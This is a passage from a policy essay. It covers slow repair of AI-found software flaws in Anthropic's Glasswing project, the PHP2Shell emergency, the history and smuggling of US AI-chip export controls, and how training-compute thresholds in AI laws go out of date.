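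The figure of 217 undercounts repairs. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while the 217 includes only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. VulnCheck's earlier review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), reported that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in September. The dashboard's total therefore rose by 208 in the period for which VulnCheck found 15 patches.

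VulnCheck also misreads a jump in duplicates, from 2 to 1,670, as a sign that other people are finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic waits to report them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings. Garrity's September review has better evidence of independent discovery: maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. If other defenders can find the same flaws, attackers may be able to as well.

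Even so, 629 patches are only 12% of the reported flaws. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared, but it concedes much of the criticism on its own pages. In May it wrote that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. It also calls the number of patches a lagging indicator, which is reasonable, since many of the reports are recent. But even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of that first batch after more than five months, though some reports in the batch will have been false alarms.

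If users need about six weeks to install a patch, only the patches released by late July were widely installed when the comparable open model arrived. At the pace the dashboard implies, about 280 patches had been released by late July.

Repair appears to be slower than checking, judging by Anthropic's numbers, although Anthropic calls human checking of its findings "the rate limiting step". Outside security firms had checked about 470 of the flaws reported by May and about 1,860 of those reported by November. Each week they checked roughly 60 more, while maintainers patched 23. Hiring more people to check findings would therefore lengthen the maintainers' queue without producing many more repairs.

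### When more reports mean fewer repairs

Reporting flaws faster can slow their repair. Suppose a maintainer has 40 hours a week, checking a report takes one hour, repairing a genuine flaw takes five, and half of the reports are genuine. With ten reports a week, the maintainer can check them all and make five repairs. With thirty, checking takes 30 hours, which leaves time for only two repairs.

Anthropic has sent 3,225 of its reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, often at the maintainers' request. Poireault reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and examined 34 of them. Nineteen were not security flaws, and six were minor. Claude's severity ratings don't help maintainers much in choosing which reports to read first. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5%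 critical or high, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

Cornelißen's own, much smaller scanning project checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported in 15 projects. The scanning project may have picked easier cases, but the difference from Anthropic's 12% is large enough to suggest that a few well-prepared reports do more good than many rough ones.

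Companies that own their code can also repair it much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, nearly as many as the whole open-source effort seems to have delivered in time. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco may have made many more repairs that the dashboard doesn't show. Glasswing's public record therefore understates what the head start achieved, although nobody outside the project can say by how much.

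However, not every repair made with AI resulted from restricted access. Anthropic reports that business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. Many defenders could therefore have started work without waiting for restricted access.

### Whether the danger compounds

Clubic, a French technology site, reported in November 2026 that people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year by the middle of the month, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, which implies about 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with fewer than 700 the year before.

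A doubling from one year to the next does not by itself show compounding, since a single new tool could cause a one-time jump. Finding one flaw does not usually make the next easier to find, and each program contains a limited number. But better models and more computing power do speed up discovery. Anthropic's list of possible flaws grew by about 200 a week from late May to early September and by about 1,500 a week from then until November. These rates are rough because the company updates the list in batches, and they partly reflect how hard it searched. The number of patches grew by only 20 to 25 a week throughout. The gap between discovery and repair is therefore widening, even if discovery does not compound.

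The 1.4% figure is also an incomplete measure of harm. It includes only detected attacks, and attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded in the autumn. A flaw known only to attackers is not on the list. One flaw in software that runs most websites can matter more than a thousand in obscure programs. However, defenders often record a flaw when they release a fix for it, so part of the increase reflects successful repair.

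VulnCheck found 442 recorded flaws credited to Anthropic and evidence that attackers had used two of them. It takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. At the general rate of exploitation, attackers would have used about six. The difference is too small to prove anything, and the number would also be low if Glasswing had got the repairs out before attackers learned of the flaws.

### The PHP emergency

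In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, set off a race between repair and attack that was measured in days. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had noticed several bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In early August 2026, the security firm Calif, working with an OpenAI model, showed that they could be exploited. According to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), a small group then kept the discovery secret for about ten weeks while it prepared a repair involving some 200 files. *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus had slowed work on one of the flaws for months.

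The group also gave the fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release, which protected many sites at once. Waiting did little harm while the flaws stayed secret, but every week carried some risk that attackers would learn of them. Amazon recorded an attack attempt on 17 October, so someone had probably stolen the details or found the flaws independently. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that word of the flaws leaked on 20 October, a day before the planned announcement. PHP released its fixes early, on 21 October.

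Operators then had to patch their sites quickly, because attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had found that Mythos could turn an already disclosed Windows flaw into a working attack in 31 minutes, according to Axios. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how many site operators needed longer than that to work out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to confirm that it was in place.

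The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. This was sensible because a permanent repair was hours or days away.

By 26 October one monitoring group had recorded more than 50,000 attack attempts from over 600 internet addresses. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that some attacks had worked against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately made easy to attack. Nobody had reported widespread exploitation. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry had overreacted. The outcome alone doesn't show whether it had, because Whittaker credits both the early distribution of fixes and the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit. But closing a site for a day does little harm compared with losing control of it, so the precautions were reasonable given what operators knew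 on 21 October.

Many servers remained unpatched at the end of the month. PHP also had another serious flaw, which became public on 23 October, two days after the emergency fixes. This time the project did not have ten weeks of secrecy in which to write a repair. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 19 November, nearly four weeks after the flaw became public, that the project was still preparing one.

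## American export controls on AI chips

A government can more easily control who gets AI chips than who gets model weights, because anyone can copy weights, while the chips come from a handful of factories. The United States has tried to control access to the chips since October 2022, when it began requiring licences to export the most advanced ones to China. It aims to limit the computing power Chinese companies have for training and running frontier models, for both military and civilian purposes. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips in dispute.

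These controls have had several intervention delays. Each version left a legal way around it, which the government took one to four years to close.

### Rules and loopholes since 2022

The original rules covered chips that were fast both at computing and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections, and sold them to China legally. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), which runs the controls, tightened the rules a year later. By then Chinese companies had the chips they needed for some important models. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

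Nvidia next designed the H20 to comply with the tighter rules. The government did not require a licence for it until April 2025, 18 months after those rules came out. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by then. Together, these chips had about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s. The H100 is a leading Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a standard unit.

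Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the H20 ban lasted only three months. Fortune (2025) reported that about two weeks after it ended, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over fears that the H20 could be tracked and switched off remotely, and that Nvidia denied the chip had these capabilities. China then imposed its own restrictions on H20 imports.

Another gap was high-bandwidth memory, which an AI chip needs to supply its processor with data quickly enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not restrict this memory until December 2024, more than two years after the first chip controls, so manufacturers could stockpile it in the meantime. If a manufacturer has 18 months' supply on the day a ban starts, the ban has no effect on its output for 18 months, and any warning beforehand lets it buy more. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected Huawei to be able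 to make millions of AI chips in 2025 but to run short of memory in 2026. Huawei had also got around weak customer checks at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer.

In one case the measure never took effect. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May, according to JD Supra. That month the Trump administration, facing protests from industry and allied governments, announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the government did not formally withdraw most of the rule until November 2026, and until then companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

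The government also loosened the controls. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. A January 2026 rule capped sales to China at half the number shipped to American customers. Still, Grunewald estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. That month Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China even though it still had American approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

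### How many chips smugglers moved

Smuggling probably brought more computing power into China than the H20 did. Epoch AI estimated the amount in two ways. For one estimate, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or were diverted, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected cases, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of the total, and arrived at 530,000. For the other, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each seemed to sell, and got 700,000.

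Epoch AI's combined estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China had acquired about 1.2 million more through legal imports and its own factories. Smuggled chips therefore made up about 35% of the total, with a range from 19% to 57%. H20s made up about 12%.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together.

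Trade records support the view that smuggling is large. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company data to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of servers and cooling, that is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. This is well above Epoch AI's central figure but within its range, and it covers most of an additional year.

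### From smuggling to detection

On 17 May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the company's chips to China (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). American prosecutors now allege that $510 million worth of servers went there in April and May of that year, as part of a $2.5 billion scheme involving employees of the server maker Supermicro. They brought charges in March 2026, about ten months after those shipments.

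There were earlier clues. Grunewald notes that a little-known Bangkok company reportedly received the $2.5 billion worth of servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

Officials can also be slow to act on a suspicion. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025. When Nvidia checked at the government's request in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said that it had located "substantially" all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted officials. The department restricted exports to Megaspeed only on 23 November 2026, within three weeks of press reports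 about a Megaspeed executive's ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. That was about a year after the check, a delay that better detection would not have shortened.

### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent restricted chips in another country and use them over the internet. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. That capacity was on course to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

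The government was slow to tackle the loophole but then moved quickly. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials began mapping these rentals after the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The new rule took effect on 19 November, four days after its announcement. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. The diffusion rule would have covered these countries 18 months earlier.

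| Route | Period | H100-equivalents | Share of China's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 sales | 2024 to April 2025 | 220,000 | 12% at the end of 2025 |
| Smuggling | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | 35% (19–57%) at the end of 2025 |
| Licensed H200 sales | December 2025 to November 2026 | 40,000 | About 1% in late 2026 |
| Rental abroad | 2026 | 1 million | Up to 30% in late 2026 |

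The shares for late 2026 are rough and rest on Grunewald's estimate that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's capacity, which implies a total of at least 3.5 million H100-equivalents. The licensed sales that caused much political argument were tiny compared with rentals.

Closing the rental loophole late is also less damaging than the figure suggests. A rented chip stays in a data centre whose owner depends on American suppliers and can cut off the customer, much as OpenAI can withdraw a hosted model. If the rule works, it can remove most of the existing million and prevent the 1.8 million that would have followed. By contrast, the H20s and smuggled chips will stay in China.

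The early effects were strong. Nanos and colleagues describe reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related projects. But data centre owners with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips. If smugglers buy them, the rule will have caused the United States to lose its ability to cut off access to those chips.

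Some legal routes remain. The licence requirement starts at the equivalent of about 760 H100s in one data centre or a group of linked ones. A Chinese company could rent less than that at each of several unconnected data centres. This might be enough to run models, but it would be awkward for training a frontier model, which takes far more chips. Nanos and colleagues also point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

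### What a late ban on sales can still do

Because chips do not produce more chips, the world's stock would grow by the same amount each year if factory output were constant. Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips were about 3% of the stock implies a total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. But output is rising fast because demand is. ABC News cites an International Energy Agency estimate that five large technology companies spent over $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and would spend 75% more in 2026.

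China's capacity is growing too. If rentals account for 1 million of the 3.5 million, about 2.5 million H100-equivalents were inside the country in late 2026, up from 1.9 million at the end of 2025. Its own production is harder to estimate. Excluding H20s, legal imports and domestic chips together came to about 1 million by the end of 2025, so Chinese factories had supplied at most about half of the capacity inside the country.

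A ban on sales can work even when it starts late, because the need for chips compounds. Suppose a company needs twice as much computing power each year to keep up with its rivals, and a ban stops it from getting any more. After one year it has half of what it needs, and after three years it has an eighth. If a fifth of its chips also wear out or become too inefficient to use each year, it has about 6% of what it needs after three years. These fractions are the same whether the ban begins in 2022 or 2026.

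Delay still matters because the company can double its stock during each extra year before the ban. Banning sales a year later can therefore leave it with twice as much computing power on any date after the ban. This gives a government that expects a decisive event in 2028 good reason to hurry, but a lost year matters less in a competition that may last decades.

The example assumes that the company has no other supplier, and Rhodium Group's scenarios show how much this assumption matters. In 2027, five years after the first controls, strict enforcement would raise the ratio of American to Chinese computing power from 6 to 12. By 2030, the ratio also depends on how many chips Chinese factories produce.

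| Ratio of American to Chinese computing power in 2030 | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with rentals through American cloud companies | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement more than triples the ratio if Chinese production grows slowly, but raises it by only about two-thirds if production grows fast. These are scenarios, not forecasts, and Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy in between is more likely than either.

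### Chips that nobody can trace

Finding chips after their sale becomes harder with every shipment. On Epoch AI's central estimates, smugglers moved about 160,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. A search that began at the end of 2025 would have had four times as much computing power to find as one that began a year earlier. The number of chips smuggled per year rose by about two-thirds, and the average chip was nearly twice as powerful.

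The amount of untraced hardware grows with factory output and with the share that goes missing. Delaying a search therefore adds to the backlog, but hidden chips do not multiply like infections in an epidemic. However, each resale adds an owner to trace, and reselling restricted chips is legal in China. According to Chinese financing documents cited by Grunewald, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

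Barnett argues that tracking new chips at the few factories that make them is much easier than finding those already sold, and that a wide spread of AI hardware may be effectively irreversible. Such a spread would also make any later treaty harder to verify. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies would have to use a special tool to verify who is using its advanced chips and where, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). The tool can do little about chips that smugglers already have, but those chips will matter less as they age.

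### Whether the controls have worked

Supporters say the controls are working and need more time. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) expected the gap in AI capability between the United States and China to widen as the controls took hold. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said the company's problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips. Chinese buyers also pay one and a half to two times the normal price for smuggled chips, which would make little sense if domestic ones were as good.

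The performance of Chinese models gives less support. DeepSeek-R1 came out a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1 and performed about as well, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed models when Moonshot published its weights. The lag has not clearly grown, as Egan expected it would. But these models do not show what Chinese developers could do under controls that worked. In addition to the documents about Moonshot, there is Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026), which reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's restricted newer generation, in Chinese models. American officials have in effect conceded that the controls had gaps. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule is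 meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions.

Huang takes the opposite view and in 2025 called export control "a failure" (Tom's Hardware, *Export control was a failure*). He and others argue that tighter controls push China to become self-reliant sooner. Nvidia would gain from looser controls, but the argument should still be taken seriously. China has put close to $100 billion into its chip industry through a state investment fund. It also restricted the H20 just when the United States had allowed it again, which it would not have done if it only wanted to buy American chips.

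Rhodium Group's scenarios suggest that this effect would have to be very large to make the controls backfire by 2030. Even if strict enforcement were the only reason Chinese production grew fast instead of slowly, the ratio in 2030 would be 5, the same as with looser controls and slow production, and the American lead would have been larger in the years before that. But after 2030, China would have a strong chip industry that it might otherwise have lacked, so Huang's argument is stronger over the long term.

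The controls might also have slowed Chinese production more than they did. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* argues that Chinese chip and memory factories could not make even their present modest output without foreign tools that the United States could control, and that the Trump administration has done almost nothing about them. Announcing limits on chips while leaving the tools available gives a rival a reason and the means to build its own industry.

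A third argument is that chips matter less as developers learn to do more with fewer of them. Egan cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a country with a sixth of its rival's computing power could match the rival's present models after about 21 months, and one with a twelfth after about 29. Doubling the gap would therefore gain the leader only eight months, and faster efficiency improvements would shrink that gain. Real lags are much shorter than 21 months, partly because followers can copy methods and train on the leader's outputs.

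Efficiency gains weaken the controls' ability to keep a particular capability out of China more than their ability to preserve a lead. The leader can use the same improvements, and its extra chips let it run more experiments and serve more users. Even Liang, whose company is best known for using fewer chips, complained about not having enough.

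## Licensing and reporting laws triggered by training compute

Better algorithms gradually weaken a chip ban, but they can completely exempt a dangerous model from a law that applies only above a fixed amount of training compute. The European Union and California have such laws, and the United States government had a similar rule for about a year.

Lawmakers chose compute because it is one of the few things a developer knows about a model before training it, whereas the model's abilities can only be tested afterward. A company plans and pays for each training run, so it can tell in advance whether a rule will apply. More compute has generally produced more capable models. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

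Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the biggest spenders tend to discover new capabilities first. OpenAI's GPT-4, probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, showed new abilities in mathematical reasoning and coding. Specialised models are an exception. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations to train, and similar tools might one day help someone design a biological weapon.

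### Thresholds and duties

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Period | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | January 2024 to January 2025 | Tell the government about training, the security of the weights and safety test results |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Since August 2025 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft |
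| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and report critical incidents |

The American order had a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government collect information from industry. According to a memorandum by LawAI, a legal research institute, the Commerce Department began requiring reports by 29 January 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

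The AI Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk". Its developer can try to show that it does not, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a smaller model that it considers equally risky. In California, only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a safety framework.

Under a reporting duty, a company has to inform the government but need not wait for an answer. If the report reveals a danger, officials still have to decide what to do and find a legal power to do it, while people may already be using the model. Under a licence, which none of these rules requires, the developer may not train or release the model until a regulator approves. This removes the intervention delay for each model the licence covers, but it also delays safe models.

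The difference between a licence and a reporting duty matters most for models with open weights. If officials need a month to act on a report, they can still have a hosted model withdrawn, but they can't recall published weights. The EU's AI Act falls between a reporting duty and a licence. Developers don't need approval before release, but since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to order a model's withdrawal.

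### How a fixed threshold ages

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The table shows how many operations it would take to match a model that originally needed 10^26.

| Years later | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Sixtyfold a year |
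|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3×10^25 | 1.7×10^25 | 1.7×10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 | 2.8×10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7×10^24 | 4.6×10^23 | 4.6×10^20 |

At the central rate, a capability that needed 10^26 operations needs only 10^25 after about 15 months. The threshold in the law stays the same while models near the threshold become more capable, including those just below it that are exempt from the duties.

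The time it takes to pass a law makes this worse. Suppose lawmakers want to cover a dangerous capability that takes 10^26 operations when they start drafting, and the law takes effect two years later. They would have to set the threshold 36 times lower, at 2.8×10^24, to cover that capability on the first day. That threshold would seem absurdly strict at the time of drafting because it would also cover many harmless models.

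A fixed threshold can still give warning of *new* capabilities. Pilz and colleagues point out that better efficiency lets more developers afford a given capability and gives the biggest spenders a better model for the same money. If these spenders' largest runs stay above the threshold, regulators will hear about a new capability when it first appears, but not about the smaller developers who reproduce it a year or two later.

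### Where the sixfold estimate comes from

Ho and colleagues first needed a single scale for models that had taken different tests. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and estimated how capable each model was and how difficult each benchmark. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k ln F + b.

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is how good the algorithms are. If better algorithms raise b by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. Δb is estimated at 0.297 and k at 0.168, so the factor is about 5.9.

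The weak point is the estimate of k. To separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, Ho and colleagues needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. They had enough data for only three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The estimates of k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. A lower k means that extra compute adds less capability, so better algorithms must account for more of the progress. With Δb at 0.297, a k of 0.12 implies a twelvefold annual improvement, and a k of 0.20 implies a little over fourfold. Including statistical error widens the range to between no improvement and fiftyfold.

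The estimate also depends on the choice of models. The sixfold figure is based on the most capable models. When Ho and colleagues used the most efficient ones instead, they estimated ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. They also left out distilled models, which need less training compute because they learn from a larger model's outputs.

Older estimates are lower, but they concern different tasks. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that matching a 2012 image-recognition model took 44 times less compute by 2019, or about 1.7 times less each year. Later research on image recognition, cited by Pilz and colleagues, found that the compute required halved every nine months, or fell by a factor of 2.5 a year.

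Efficiency may also improve faster for large models than for small ones. Ho and colleagues assume the same rate at every size because they lack the data to check. This is a particular problem for lawmakers because their thresholds apply to the largest models. Sixfold is a reasonable central estimate, but a law should still work if the actual rate is well above or below it.

### Claude models below the threshold

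On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that these models include some that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that an Anthropic employee confirmed that the figure includes the later stages of training. Many of the models used considerably less than 10^26.

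California's threshold is therefore too high to cover some frontier models. Anthropic probably remains covered, because one model above the threshold is enough, and a commenter in the same discussion notes that the statement does not rule out that its strongest models used more compute. But the duty to publish a report applies to each frontier model separately, and a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not legally a frontier model. Anthropic publishes safety reports anyway, but a less careful company could build equally capable models without crossing the threshold and would then have no duties under the law.

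The EU's lower threshold probably still covers most of these models. At sixfold a year, however, it is only about 15 months behind California's.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders therefore can't reliably tell which models a law covers, and regulators have to depend on the developer's own count or inspect its records. Even so, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company's total supply may be a better guide to its prospects than the size of any one training run.

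### Eighteen months to act

In October 2024 Anthropic urged governments to act on AI within 18 months, warning that time to prevent risks was running out. By the end of that period, in April 2026, California and New York had passed laws on frontier models, and the EU had begun to apply duties it had adopted before Anthropic's appeal, but Congress had passed nothing comparable. Illinois also passed a law in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Governments had acted in time to learn more about the danger, but they had mostly not gained the power to stop a release.

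California passed its law on the second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes how SB 53 incorporated their recommendations in July 2025. Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

Outside checks will take longer still. De Boer reports in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that the state has created a system for certifying independent AI auditors, but that the full register does not have to be running until January 2029.

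The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 and August 2027 to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay leaves people unprotected for longer, and the number affected grows as use of these systems spreads. But better algorithms will not make the rules obsolete in the meantime, because the duties depend on what a system is for, such as choosing job applicants, and not on the compute used to train it.

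In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that policymakers' new willingness to act was still at least a year behind the technology. He considers transparency laws no longer sufficient and wants independent testers to examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

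### The case against early rules

Amodei also defends the earlier restraint, arguing that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created paperwork while missing the real dangers. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the same dilemma in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, and present SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules later.

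Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and later joined OpenAI, argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin that rules are hard to change once institutions have adapted to them. A mistaken early rule could therefore, in his view, bring about the outcome it was meant to prevent. His example is open models, which might turn out to be a terrible idea or might stop a few AI companies from gaining enormous power. In the second case, a rule that discouraged open models would do lasting damage. Ball thinks nobody knows enough yet to take big steps in either direction.

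Ball also predicted that compute thresholds would become outdated, and Kaplan's disclosure supports this. It is less clear that early laws lock governments into outdated thresholds. SB 1047, which Ball opposed, would have let a state agency change its compute threshold starting in 2027, and the American order was revoked in a single day. Lock-in is a more serious worry when a rule creates large organisations with an interest in keeping it, such as a licensing agency or an industry of approved testers.

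Governments can learn by waiting. Ball supported SB 53 a year after opposing SB 1047, partly because new "reasoning" models had shown how fast capabilities were advancing. The value of waiting depends on whether such lessons arrive before the harm does. A legislature can fix a bad reporting rule in a year or two, with some paperwork wasted, but it can't make up for a missing licence requirement once someone has published a dangerous model. Ball's argument is therefore a good reason to hesitate over an elaborate licensing system, but a weak reason to postpone reports and testing. Ball makes a similar distinction and favours measures that would be useful whatever course AI takes.

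### Lower and adjustable thresholds

The simplest remedy is to lower the compute threshold. A draft federal bill by Anthropic sets it at 10^25. The technology investor David Sacks objects that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

A rough calculation supports Sacks. If an H100 chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million. Pilz and colleagues cite research showing that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so the same run would cost about $7 million two years later. Many startups could afford that. A fixed threshold can thus burden a startup that trained an ordinary model inefficiently while missing a better-run company that built a more dangerous model with less compute.

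In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend definitions that officials can update without a new law. The European Commission already has this power. In California, a state department must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

If a regulator reviews a training-compute threshold once a year and needs six months to change it, the threshold in force will be between six and eighteen months old. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the threshold will be between 2.4 and 15 times too high to cover the capability it was chosen for. Regulators could allow for this by setting the threshold lower than they currently need.

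Lawmakers might instead set the threshold in law to fall sixfold each year. But if the true rate were threefold, the threshold would be eight times too low after three years, and if the true rate were sixtyfold, it would be a thousand times too high. A regulator can respond to new evidence, although the evidence is noisy. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two or three months, but their method also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the pace had not changed.

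Even a perfectly adjusted threshold would eventually stop working. Barnett expects that regulating by compute will become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model. A card that performs 10^14 useful operations a second would complete about 3×10^21 in a year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 3×10^21 in just under six years, so the card could then train it in a year, ignoring memory limits. That point would be more than nine years away if the requirement falls threefold a year, and about two and a half if it falls sixtyfold.

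### Triggers based on capability or on the company

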